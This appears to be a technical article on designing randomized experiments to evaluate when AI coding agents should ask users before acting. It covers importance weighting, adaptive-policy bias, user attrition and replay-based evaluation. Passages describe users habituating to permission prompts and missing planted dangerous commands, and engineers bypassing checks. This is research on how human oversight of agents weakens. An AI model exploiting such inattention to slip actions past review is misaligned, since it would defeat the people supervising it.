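*How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) found a much clearer immediate effect in Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. The trial randomized 349 users at 8 p.m. each day for 30 days (10,470 randomizations). The app sent its standard reminder with probability 0.3, one of 30 new messages with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. Users opened the app within an hour on 12% to 13% of evenings with a message and 3.6% of evenings without one. After adjustment, a message made opening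 the app within the hour 3.5 times as likely (interval 2.9 to 4.3). Over 24 hours, the ratio was only about 1.3.

Bell and colleagues did not detect a decline in the effect over the month, but their interval for the daily change allows for anything from the effect halving over 30 days to it growing by about 40%. Opening an app is also an easy outcome to influence, and the trial couldn't measure whether people drank less, because the drinking diaries were too incomplete. Similarly, showing that users answer an agent's questions would not show that the questions help.

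### Trials with language models

*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that randomly picked one of five ways to produce a motivational message each day. Three used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, and two used fixed templates. Across 941 ratings from 54 people, the language model's messages averaged 3.79 to 3.89 out of 5, and the template messages averaged 2.62 to 2.76. Song and colleagues point out that the template messages were also shorter, which may explain part of the gap.

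*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the same trial, in which each method had a probability of 0.2. When the language model was free to choose among four persuasion techniques, it relied heavily on one, while a separate learning algorithm kept trying all four. An agent's own choices about when to ask may vary just as little, which is another reason to leave the random draw to a separate gate.

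Participants picked the time of their daily message, so this trial didn't test when to interrupt them. *The Last JITAI* (2025) had GPT-4 decide whether to send a prompt, but only for three fictional heart patients in a total of 15 situations. Neither study randomized whether a language model interrupted a person at work.

### Which steps should be eligible?

HeartSteps never sent a suggestion if the phone's sensors indicated that the person might be driving. A company can similarly exclude from randomization any step where one of the two actions would be unacceptable. For a coding agent, that means always asking before it publishes a package, changes a production database or deletes anything without a backup. The company should also exclude unattended runs and steps where an employer's rule requires a question.

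Qian and colleagues note that data from HeartSteps can't inform a policy for people who are driving. Similarly, an agent trial would provide no data on how a different check-in policy would work at the steps it excludes from randomization. A company can include more steps by making more actions reversible. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents provide checkpoints and rollback for other actions as well as code changes. Randomizing check-ins before a deletion is much safer if the user can undo the deletion for a week.

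Within the eligible set, the probability of asking can increase with risk. The figures below are invented.

| Type of step | Share of steps | Usual policy | Probability of asking in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | 60% | Act | 0.1 |
| Edit project files | 30% | Act | 0.1 |
| Delete a file that a backup can restore | 8% | Ask | 0.9 |
| Publish, deploy or delete without a backup | 2% | Ask | 1 (not eligible) |

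Both actions have a probability of at least 0.1 on every eligible step. This minimum, called an exploration floor, limits the importance weight to at most $1/0.1 = 10$ for a single decision, or 100 for two decisions together.

The floor adds many questions on common steps. Under the usual policy in the table, the agent asks 10 questions per 100 steps, while in the trial it asks about 18. The trial adds nine questions about tests and edits and removes less than one about deletions. To reduce the added questions, the company could run the trial in only one session out of ten, or lower the floor for tests to 0.02 and accept weights of up to 50.

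It also helps to measure how often each kind of step occurs before setting the probabilities. The team behind Wysa, a mental health app, plans to do this for prompts to people with chronic pain. Its protocol, *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025), describes a four-week trial to record how often the conditions for each prompt arise, followed by a 12-week micro-randomized trial. An agent's gate could run silently for a week and log the questions the agent would have asked.

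Users will still miss some check-in questions. The HeartSteps team had planned for two suggestions a day, but found in pilot tests that people missed about one a day because their phones were in a bag or a coat, so the team raised the average to three. The analyst should still count unanswered questions as asked, because dropping them would bring back the selection bias that randomizing removed.

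### Randomizing steps, sessions or users

A company can also choose the agent's check-in policy at random once per session or once per user, and keep that policy for the whole period. How often it randomizes affects what the experiment measures and the resources it requires.

| Unit | What the comparison estimates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Step | The immediate effect of one question, given how often the agent asks otherwise | The agent's behavior varies within a task |
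| Session | The effect of a policy on a whole task, including repairs later in the session | Fewer independent draws, and habits can carry over to the next session |
| User | The effect of working under one policy for weeks | The most users and the longest wait |

The Drink Less trial randomized by two of these units, the evening and the user, and shows that randomizing by user requires more users. Besides the 349 people whose messages varied each evening, Bell and colleagues assigned 120 users to get the standard reminder every day and 97 to get none. The median user stopped using the app after 11 days with either daily reminders or random messages, and after 7 days with no messages. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.42). Detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in the share of users who had stopped would have required 372 users per group. The trial was large enough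 to measure a message's effect over the next hour, but too small to establish whether a month of messages kept people using the app.

Some questions require randomizing users. A trial of BariFit, an app for people who have had weight-loss surgery, randomized food-logging reminders daily but assigned each participant at the start to one of two formulas for setting step goals. Qian and colleagues explain that the aim was to compare the two formulas as complete strategies, not to find the best moment for each. A company choosing between two finished check-in policies has the same aim, so it too would need to assign each user to one policy at the start.

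### How many steps would a trial need?

Suppose a company randomizes check-ins before file edits and records whether the user has to undo the edit within a day. It expects this to happen for 6% of edits when the agent acts and 4% when it asks. (These and the other figures in this calculation are invented.) Let $q_0 = 0.06$, $q_1 = 0.04$ and let $p$ be the probability of asking. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the standard formula gives the number of edits as

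$$N = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{q_1(1-q_1)/p + q_0(1-q_0)/(1-p)}{(q_1 - q_0)^2}.$$

If each user contributes 40 eligible edits, the requirements are as follows.

| Probability of asking | Edits | Users | Questions | Extra undone edits, compared with always asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,800 | 219 | 880 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 3,700 | 93 | 1,860 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 11,900 | 298 | 10,700 | 24 |

An even split between asking and not asking needs the fewest users, but it isn't always the best design. If the agent currently acts without asking, having it ask with probability 0.1 gets the answer with less than half as many new questions as an even split. If it currently asks every time, having it ask with probability 0.9 exposes users to the fewest extra mistakes, although this needs three times as many users as an even split.

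Randomizing users instead would further increase the number of edits needed, because 40 edits by one person are less informative than 40 edits by different people. If each user makes $m$ edits and the correlation between two edits by the same user is $\rho$, the number needed is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With $m = 40$ and $\rho = 0.05$, this factor is 2.95, so an even split would require about 275 users instead of 93. Randomizing steps largely avoids this increase because each user provides data on both actions, unless the effect of asking differs a lot from person to person.

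Comparing two kinds of question takes much more data than comparing a question with no question. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, calculate that a trial like Drink Less would need 1,197 users to distinguish its two types of message, whose estimated ratios were 3.27 and 3.62. They advise planners to assume an effect at the low end of the plausible range. They also suggest adding 10% to 20% to the sample when the probabilities are unequal and earlier prompts may change how much outcomes vary.

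### When the policy learns during the trial

A company may want to change the check-in probabilities as evidence comes in, for example by having the agent ask less often about commands that have gone well. Earlier data then affect which data the company collects next, which can make ordinary averages and confidence intervals unreliable.

A small example shows the bias. Suppose acting without asking succeeds half the time, and a policy tries it once, then tries it again only if the first attempt succeeded. Half of all runs end after one failure, with a recorded success rate of 0. A quarter end with two successes and a rate of 1, and a quarter end with a success and a failure and a rate of 0.5. The average recorded rate is 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5. The average is too low because the policy stops after an early failure and never collects the results that would correct it.

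Intervals can fail in larger samples too. Suppose asking and acting both succeed 65% of the time, but only the rate for asking is known. The policy checks the results for acting at ten evenly spaced points and stops using it as soon as its 95% interval lies entirely below 65%. This will happen in about 10% of trials, and in all of them the final interval excludes the true value. Including trials where the final interval lies entirely above 65%, the interval misses the true value about 12% of the time instead of 5%. A safety rule that stops the trial after too many bad outcomes causes the same problem, so the analyst has to allow for it in advance.

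Importance weights correct the average if the gate records the probability it used at each step. In the tiny example, the policy could act on the second attempt with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure. Dividing each result by the probability used for that attempt, then averaging over both attempts, gives an estimate with an expected value of 0.5. But as a policy's probabilities move toward 0 or 1, it may choose one action so rarely that a few very large weights dominate the estimate. The errors then don't follow the bell curve that ordinary confidence intervals assume.

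Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2021 that gives less influence to results from periods when the action was rare. If $e_t$ is the probability of the action at step $t$ and $\hat\Gamma_t$ is the usual weighted or doubly robust score for that step, a simple version is

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_t \sqrt{e_t}\;\hat\Gamma_t}{\sum_t \sqrt{e_t}}.$$

The variance of a score is roughly proportional to $1/e_t$, so multiplying the score by $\sqrt{e_t}$ makes every step contribute about the same variance. An exploration floor also helps. A floor of 0.1, for example, limits a score's variance to about five times what it was at a probability of 0.5. However, adaptive weighting gives more weight to periods when the policy often took the action. If the effect of a question fades as it did in HeartSteps, the estimate will reflect the effect in some weeks more than in others.

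A policy that learns from all users at once can violate an assumption behind Lin and Qian's intervals, that each user's data are independent of everyone else's. In the trial Hofer and colleagues describe, the learning algorithm used one model for all participants, so one person's rating could change the message another received. A classifier that a company retrains on all users' approvals would have the same effect. The simplest protection is to set aside some sessions in which the probabilities stay fixed and analyze those separately.

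Alternatively, the company can assign users to a learning policy or a fixed one and compare the groups. *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention* reports on DIAMANTE, a six-month trial of text messages for physical activity that compared random messages with messages chosen by a learning algorithm. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Armento Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of an exercise app, in which an adaptive policy did better than fixed behavioral rules. This kind of comparison evaluates the whole learning process, including its early mistakes, and not just the final policy.

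### What would users have to accept?

In the Drink Less trial, 40% of the people asked for consent did not give it, so the results apply to people who were willing to take part. The same would be true of an agent trial, and the users who decline may be the ones who most dislike interruptions or most fear mistakes. A company could avoid this by enrolling everyone under its general terms, but then users would not know that chance determines whether the agent consults them before changing their files.

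A user notices a needless question at once and can complain, but may not learn of an omitted one until much later. Needless questions may also do less visible harm. Wu and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for future studies, that developers review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session. If so, extra questions about test runs could make a user careless about a deletion an hour later, and measuring only the immediate outcome of the test run would miss this effect.

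Unpredictable behavior is a larger problem for an agent than for a walking app, whose users don't rely on a suggestion arriving. A user who has seen the agent ask before three deletions may stop watching because they expect it to ask before the fourth. Choosing the policy at random once per session keeps the agent consistent within a task, and the product can show the policy at the start so that the user knows when to watch more closely. If it does, the trial measures the combined effect of the policy and its announcement.

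Users should also keep control of their settings during the trial. Drink Less disabled its own notification switch for participants, but they could still block messages in the phone's settings. HeartSteps let people pause suggestions for up to eight hours. If a user tells an agent to always ask before certain steps, it should always ask from then on and exclude those steps from randomization. If many users give that instruction soon after the agent skips a question, they probably wanted to be asked, and a count of undone edits wouldn't show this.

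## What if the policy changes how users behave later?

An agent's check-ins can change how users respond to later ones. Someone who has answered 60 permission prompts today may read the next one less carefully, or turn the prompts off. Ignoring this effect in an estimate means assuming users would respond to a new policy exactly as they did to the old one.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code users who signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

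Other explanations fit the same figures. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may simply have needed a while to find the setting they preferred. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more input. And only people who keep using the agent ever reach 750 sessions. The study came out in February 2026, so those users must have averaged about five sessions a day. Suppose 20% of new users always approve automatically, the rest never do, and nobody ever changes. If 8% of the first group and 3% of the second reach 750 sessions, the share at that point is 40%. (These figures are invented.)

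*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids that last problem by comparing each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. It covers 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from coding agents on GitHub in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

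Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure code quality directly, so they can't rule out that the agents improved. The drop in comments is weak evidence of inattention, because a reviewer who finds less to object to will also write fewer comments.

### Did more prompts make testers less careful?

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with 1,053 paid testers measured attention more directly. Partway through each coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands. The share who caught the command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

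If the number of prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one was random, we could conclude that people become less careful as a session goes on. Anthropic doesn't say that it was. If the number depended on the tester's pace, people who click through prompts quickly would be more common among those who had seen 50. Suppose careful testers catch 20% of dangerous commands and careless ones catch none, however far into the session they are. The catch rates would still be 17% early and 5% late if careful testers made up 85% of the early group and 25% of the late one. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't compare the same person early and late.

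Anthropic's classifier blocked about the same share of commands throughout, which makes it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognize. But even placing the dangerous command at a random point in the session wouldn't separate the effect of prompts from the effect of time, because a tester who has seen more prompts has usually also worked longer. An experimenter could separate the two by randomizing how often prompts appear and planting the dangerous command at the same minute of every session.

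Fatigue is still a plausible explanation. Participants in the study by Salerno and colleagues described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The calculation below assumes that the number of prompts causes the whole difference between 17% and 5%.

### The error in the estimate

Suppose a company's agent asks before most commands, and the company is considering a sparse policy that would ask each user only 100 questions a month, ten of them about harmful actions. In the log, users have typically answered 50 or more questions by the time one about a harmful action appears, so they catch 5% of harmful actions. Applying that rate to the sparse policy gives an estimate of 0.5 catches per user a month. But users who see few questions would stay attentive and catch 17%, or 1.7 a month.

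This error can change the decision. If each question takes half a minute and each harmful action takes an hour to repair, the 100 questions take 50 minutes a month. The estimate from the log is that they would save 30 minutes of repairs, but they would actually save 102. The company might stop asking questions because its old policy had got users into the habit of not reading them. All these figures except the catch rates are invented.

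The estimate can also be too high. Using a log from attentive users under a sparse policy, we would estimate that users under a busy policy would catch 1.7 of the same ten harmful actions, but those users would be tired and catch only 0.5.

Randomizing single steps would not reveal the problem, because such a trial produces almost no data on users who are rarely asked. If the agent asks with probability one half at each of 100 eligible steps in a session, fewer than 1 session in 500 would contain 35 questions or fewer. Even in those sessions, users might still be tired from the previous day's questions.

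### How do past check-ins affect the estimate?

Let $U_t$ be the user's state at decision point $t$, including their trust, attention, fatigue and saved settings. The agent's choice to ask or act and the outcome of that choice change the state to $U_{t+1}$. The new state affects how the user answers, whether they interrupt, which settings they save and which tasks they give the agent. Those tasks in turn affect the next context, $X_{t+1}$.

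Let $m(x,u,a)$ be the average outcome of action $a$ in context $x$ for a user in state $u$. If the context doesn't include the user state, the log gives the average

$$\sum_u P_{\pi_0}(U_t = u \mid X_t = x)\; m(x,u,a),$$

while the value of the target policy depends on

$$\sum_u P_{\pi}(U_t = u \mid X_t = x)\; m(x,u,a).$$

In the example, almost all users are tired under $\pi_0$ and attentive under $\pi$. Weighting the current decision corrects for how often the agent asks, but not for whether the user is tired or attentive when answering.

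The user state also affects what happens when the agent acts without asking. If people learn to watch an agent that rarely asks, as the rise in interruptions suggests, they will stop some mistakes early. A log from users used to approving every command would then make acting without asking look worse than it would be a few weeks after the policy change.

Saved settings are the easiest part of the state to record, and many users change them. In its August post, Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips nearly all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The share who had written their own rule allowing shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Frequent prompts may cause some of these changes. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its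 engineers to bypass checks entirely. A policy that prompts users too often could therefore eventually produce fewer check-ins than a more moderate one.

In principle, trajectory weights can correct for all of this without measuring the user's state, because they account for every earlier check-in. But the trajectory is now the user's whole history with the agent, which may include thousands of decisions for a regular user. Lowering the probability of asking from 0.5 to 0.2 reduced the effective sample size to 0.2% of its original value after 20 decisions.

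### When is a proxy for the user state enough?

An analyst can replace the user's full history with a proxy, such as the number of prompts the user has seen in the past hour. Suppose attention depends only on this number, and the log contains many randomized sessions with few prompts and many with 50 or more. The analyst can then estimate the catch rate at each number of prompts, calculate how many prompts the target policy would produce, and get the correct 1.7 catches.

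This works only if the proxy captures everything about earlier check-ins that affects later outcomes. A count of prompts isn't enough if their quality also matters. Two users may each have seen 20 prompts in the past hour, but if five of one user's prompts concerned real problems and none of the other's did, the first user has more reason to keep reading. Google's 2015 paper *Focus on the Long-Term* similarly found that whether people learned to ignore search ads depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before. An agent that asks fewer but better questions might therefore improve attention by more than we would predict from a count of prompts.

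A count for the past hour also misses slower changes, such as the loss of trust after the agent deleted a database last month. If chance didn't determine the count, it may reflect the person more than fatigue, since an expert who has written many allow rules will see few prompts. Response time is also an ambiguous proxy, because a careless user and one who knows the command well can both answer quickly.

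If the gate randomized earlier check-ins, an analyst can test a proxy by checking whether those check-ins still predict users' responses after accounting for the proxy and the current context. If they do, the proxy is incomplete. But a proxy that passes may still fail in conditions the log doesn't cover. For example, if every user in the log sees at least 50 prompts a day, the log has no data on how rested users respond, however well the company measures how rested they are.

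### Forecasting changes that the policy causes

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called OPEN that doesn't require a measure of the user state. OPEN estimates how a policy's results change over time and projects that change forward.

Their example is a robot that can walk or run to complete a daily task. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors, which lowers later rewards from both activities. An analyst who blames the decline on the passage of time will recommend running every day. If each day of running cuts later rewards by 1% (an invented figure), then after 23 days a robot that always runs will earn less per day than one that always walks. Constant check-ins could have a similar effect if each question helps today but makes the user less attentive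 tomorrow.

Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the average result that the target policy would get in session $i$, given the user's condition at the time. OPEN works in four steps:

1. Use importance weights to estimate $J_i(\pi)$ for each past session. Call the estimate $\hat J_i$.
2. Estimate how the result would have changed by the next session if the target policy had been running. The logged change won't do, because the logged policy helped to cause it. OPEN therefore multiplies $\hat J_{i+1}$ by $\rho_i$, the product of the importance ratios for all decisions in session $i$.
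3. Fit a regression that predicts the next session's result from the current one. Noise in $\hat J_i$ would make the relationship look too weak, so OPEN first predicts $\hat J_i$ from the session before it and uses that prediction instead.
4. Apply the fitted relationship repeatedly to forecast future sessions.

The second step relies on the equation

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[J_{i+1}(\pi) \mid J_i(\pi) = j\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\rho_i\,\hat J_{i+1} \mid J_i(\pi) = j\big].$$

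For example, suppose the regression finds that under a sparse policy, the next session's catch rate is 1.7 percentage points plus 90% of the current rate. A user who starts at 5% would reach about 13% after ten sessions and level off at 17%. (The regression is invented.)

OPEN makes three main assumptions. First, the way results change must stay the same over time, and the target policy's current result must be enough to predict how its next result will respond to whichever policy runs. Second, the logged policy must have had some chance of taking every action the target policy would take. Third, estimates from consecutive sessions must be correlated. Chandak and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the fitted relationship converges on the true relationship if the true relationship is linear.

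The first assumption is the most doubtful for check-ins. Two users may both catch 5% of harmful actions, one because they see too many prompts and the other because they don't understand the commands. Fewer prompts would help only the first user. The method can use several past sessions instead of one, which may help tell such users apart. It can't account for a new model or redesigned prompt that changes how users adapt.

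Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in simulations of the robot, a car climbing a hill, diabetes treatment and air ambulances. It often predicted future results much better than methods that ignored change or attributed it only to time, but its estimates were sometimes very noisy when conditions changed quickly. None of the tests involved people, and one illustration used 2,000 past episodes, far more than most users' histories would contain.

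The weights are also a problem, because OPEN uses the ratios from two consecutive sessions. If each session had 20 decisions and the new policy lowered the probability of checking in from 0.5 to 0.2 at each one, the effective sample size would be about 1/220,000 of the actual sample size. If the policies differed only on two deletions per session, it would be 29%.

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different kind of change. It estimates future results from past records that share features with the future period, such as the season or the day of the week. That could help a company predict how an agent will perform on weekends. But the users in those records were accustomed to the old policy, so the method doesn't show how they would adapt to a new one.

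### Measuring effects weeks after a question

The usual analysis of a micro-randomized trial covers outcomes soon after each prompt. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extends it to an outcome at the end of the trial. For check-ins, that could be the share of harmful actions a user catches in the final week. The effect compares the final outcome if the agent asks at step $t$ with the outcome if it acts, while the trial's random policy determines every other step. If every step is eligible and $p_t$ is the probability of asking, the effect is

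$$\tau(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A_t\,Y}{p_t} - \frac{(1-A_t)\,Y}{1-p_t}\right],$$

where $Y$ is the final outcome. The formula needs only the probability at step $t$, so the weights don't multiply over the whole trial. As in the short-term analysis, a model of the outcome can reduce the noise without having to be right.

The effect also includes what a question does to later eligibility. Suppose one more question makes a user 10 percentage points more likely to choose "don't ask again", and the questions this prevents would have saved 30 minutes in total. The choice then costs 3 minutes on average, which an analysis of the next half hour would miss. (These figures are invented.)

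Qian applied the method to HeartSteps to estimate how suggestions during the first five weeks affected the average daily step count in the sixth. One suggestion increased that count by an estimated 69 steps (95% interval −107 to 245). In a model where the effect changes steadily over time, the first suggestion added an estimated 344 steps (interval −74 to 761), and the effect declined for later suggestions. Qian proposes that early suggestions may help form habits. HeartSteps was small and both intervals include zero, so this idea still needs to be tested in another trial.

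These effects still depend on how often the trial sends prompts. In one of Qian's examples, each prompt is worth $\beta$, but two prompts in a row lose $\alpha$ because they burden the user. If every prompt has probability $p$, the effect of one more in the middle of the trial is

$$\beta - 2\alpha p.$$

With $\beta = \alpha = 1$, another prompt helps by 0.8 in a trial with $p = 0.1$ and hurts by 0.2 in one with $p = 0.6$. A trial with frequent prompts could therefore show that its users need fewer questions, but not how they would respond after months with an agent that hardly ever asks.

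### Long experiments with a common follow-up

A company can measure adaptation more directly by assigning users to different policies for months. But comparing the groups while their policies differ mixes the immediate effect of each policy with lasting changes in the users. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the two by giving both groups the same treatment for a while after the main experiment. Any remaining difference between the groups then comes from their earlier experience.

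The agent could check in often with half of the users and rarely with the other half for three months, then follow the same policy with everyone for two weeks. The company should leave users' saved settings alone during those two weeks and count them as an outcome, since they may be one of the earlier policy's lasting effects.

But this takes months to produce a result, so Hohnhold and colleagues also drew a new group each day from a large pool of people on the usual treatment and gave them the new treatment for only that day. Comparing each day's group with people who received the new treatment continuously shows how behavior is changing while the experiment is still running. In the invented example below, the outcome is the share of harmless test commands, written to look dangerous, that users refuse.

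| Policy for the past three months | Policy today | Test commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | Busy | 5% |
| Busy | Sparse | 8% |
| Sparse | Sparse | 17% |

In a one-day test, the sparse policy would raise the rate by 3 percentage points. The other 9 points appear only after users have had time to adapt.

Google used such experiments to study how people learn to ignore ads, and then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (2019) also recommends estimating immediate and habituation effects separately. If the immediate effect is stable, a forecast should mainly project the habituation effect.

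*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, who largely agreed that the effects seen in short tests rarely reverse direction later. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months. But one exception to the general pattern, from Facebook, closely resembles a reduction in check-ins. When Facebook limited notifications to the relevant ones, people at first spent less time on the site than a comparison group, but after a year they spent more.

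An effect can also grow or shrink a lot over time without reversing. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a change to the first page that users of a Microsoft application saw after an update. Page views fell significantly in the first week, but no significant effect remained by the end of the third. In an advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than twice as large as those after two months.

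Most of this evidence concerns engagement or revenue, so it may not predict how carefully people supervise an agent. Sigerson and colleagues also note that companies tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long-term data leave out those experiments.

### Questions that help in later sessions

A check-in can have delayed benefits too. Suppose an agent asks which of two folders to use for test data, and the user replies that test data should never go in a shared folder. The answer may save little time today but prevent a mistake next month. An analyst who measures outcomes only until the end of the session will count the time the user spent answering but miss that later benefit.

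*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of questioning Ask-to-Remember. Its benchmark has 20 synthetic users and 284 hidden preferences, such as avoiding crowded events. An agent first handles everyday tasks for a simulated user and can ask about preferences that may matter later. It then has to complete other tasks, each of which depends on one hidden preference, while the user is unavailable.

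The eight models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are older than today's best. Without special instructions, they handled 15.0% to 23.7% of the later tasks correctly. When given the relevant preference directly, they handled 82.5% to 96.7% correctly. Most failures therefore occurred because the models lacked the information, not because they couldn't use it.

Making the agents ask more did not solve this. When Wu, Zou and colleagues told the models to ask one question about preferences in every session, seven of the eight mostly did, but only 6% to 10% of their questions uncovered a relevant preference. Neither this instruction nor general advice about asking questions closed more than 15.5% of the gap for any model. A company using logs from an agent that asks poor questions could therefore underestimate the value of good ones.

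The long-term value of a question depends on how often its answer is useful. Suppose a question takes 2 minutes, has an 8% chance of revealing a preference, and each such preference prevents three 10-minute mistakes. The expected saving is $0.08 \times 3 \times 10 = 2.4$ minutes, slightly more than the cost. If 30% of questions revealed a preference, the saving would be 9 minutes. (Apart from the 8%, which is within the benchmark's range, these figures are invented.)

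The benchmark shows that such benefits are possible, but it doesn't measure how large they are in practice. Its users have fixed preferences, and its designers chose later tasks in which an agent without the relevant preference would probably make the wrong choice. To measure the benefit for real users, a company would have to randomize whether the agent asks some of these questions and follow users across sessions. It should also log which stored answers the agent used in each later decision. That record helps explain the results, but the randomized comparison is still necessary because the user might have volunteered the preference without being asked.

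### What happens when users leave?

Users who leave stop producing logs, and this can make a bad policy appear to improve. In an invented example, a policy that checks in often has 100 users. Half of them tolerate the questions and complete 90% of their tasks. The other half find the questions disruptive and complete 50%, so the average is 70%. If 30 of the second group leave within a month, the average among the remaining users rises to 79%, although no user is completing a larger share of tasks than before.

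The same error can make a policy that asks too little look better than it is. A user who loses a database may quit the same day, while a satisfied user produces hundreds more sessions. If the analyst averages over sessions, the satisfied user counts hundreds of times and the one who lost the database only once or twice.

The simplest protection is to keep every user in the group where they started and choose an outcome that is still defined if they leave, such as the number of tasks completed with the agent in three months. A user who quits after one week then has a low total instead of disappearing from the data. This total measures the benefit people got from the product, but not how they fared with whatever they used instead.

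If the company wants to know how well the policy would work if everyone stayed, the analyst can weight each remaining user by

$$\frac{1}{P(\text{still active} \mid \text{history})}.$$

In the example, only 40% of the second group remain, so each remaining user counts 2.5 times, and the average is 70% again. This works only if the log contains everything that affects both leaving and later results, and if some users of each kind stay. Without these assumptions, the 30 missing users could have completed anywhere from none to all of their tasks, so the average could be between 55% and 85%.

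Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments include too many highly active users and can miss people who don't use the product during the test. On social media, a change to content ranking may take around a month to reach half its long-term effect on how many people return each day. A two-week trial of check-ins would mostly include people who use the agent often. It could miss an occasional user who returns after three weeks, finds that the agent now deletes files without asking, and stops using it.

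## Can simulated users or replayed logs supply the missing outcomes?

Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up old records, the agent asks which of two databases to use, and the user replies "the staging one". To test a policy that asks less, an analyst could replay the user's recorded messages to a new version of the agent, one at a time. If the new version guesses instead of asking, the user's next message answers a question the agent never asked. If the agent wrongly guessed the production database, it may take that reply as a correction and recover from a mistake that a real user might not have noticed.

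Replay also fails when the new agent asks a question that the recorded agent didn't. If the recorded agent deleted a folder without asking and the new one asks first, the log contains no answer, and the user's next message may be an unrelated request. An analyst can often rerun commands in a saved copy of the project, but, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a recorded session doesn't specify how its user would respond to a different agent.

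### What replay can still measure

Until the first changed decision, the recorded session is still valid. An analyst can therefore show both policies the same recorded contexts and count how often they disagree. If a gate draws one random number per step and each policy asks when that number is below its own probability of asking, the expected rate of disagreement is

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\pi(1 \mid X_i) - \pi_0(1 \mid X_i)\big|.$$

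Lowering the probability of asking from 0.5 to 0.2 changes 30% of decisions. In a task with 20 decision points, the chance that none of them changes is less than 1 in 1,000. If the policies differ only on two deletions per task, 49% of tasks stay the same.

The share of tasks in which two policies disagree at any point limits how much switching between them can change the success rate. If they disagree in only 3% of recorded tasks, their success rates can't differ by more than 3 percentage points, because every other task would go exactly as recorded. This limit assumes that each task starts the same way under both policies, so it doesn't account for changes in users' habits.

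Even this limited use requires an accurate record of what the agent saw. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that an agent's instructions may come from several places, such as the model provider and the surrounding software, which can make its full input hard to reconstruct. The log also has to contain the action that ran, which may differ from the one the model wrote. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* describes a model in a simulated household that wrote a command to go to the garbage can. The command wasn't available then, so the software sent the agent to a cabinet.

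### Running the new policy in a model of the world

To go past the first changed decision, an analyst needs a way to generate the missing messages. In model-based evaluation, the analyst uses the log to fit a model that predicts what happens next, given the history and the agent's action. The analyst then runs the target policy in this model and uses its average result over many simulated tasks as the estimate. In the database example, a model that accurately predicted how often guesses fail and how long repairs take would give the correct loss of 12 minutes for a policy of never asking.

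Like the usual estimators, the model produces a result even for actions that never appear in the log. If the logged agent always asked which database to use, the model might predict that a guess would always be right.

The 2026 diffusion paper applies this approach to language-model agents. Its world model represents each observation, such as a web page, as a list of 64 numbers. To predict the next observation, it starts from random numbers and refines them in 50 steps, using the history and the agent's last action. The agent being evaluated then uses this prediction to pick its next action. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the task has ended. Each estimate is an average over at least 32 simulated tasks of up to 30 steps.

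The rankings were mostly right. In the same six settings where five older estimators did poorly, the average rank correlation with real results was 0.82, and the lowest was 0.67. But in five settings, the policies were one agent and four copies that took random actions 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Ranking these is probably easier than ranking two sensible check-in policies.

The estimated scores themselves were far too high. The table covers those five settings, with scores from 0 to 1.

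| Setting | Agent, real | Agent, estimated | Random actions, real | Random actions, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
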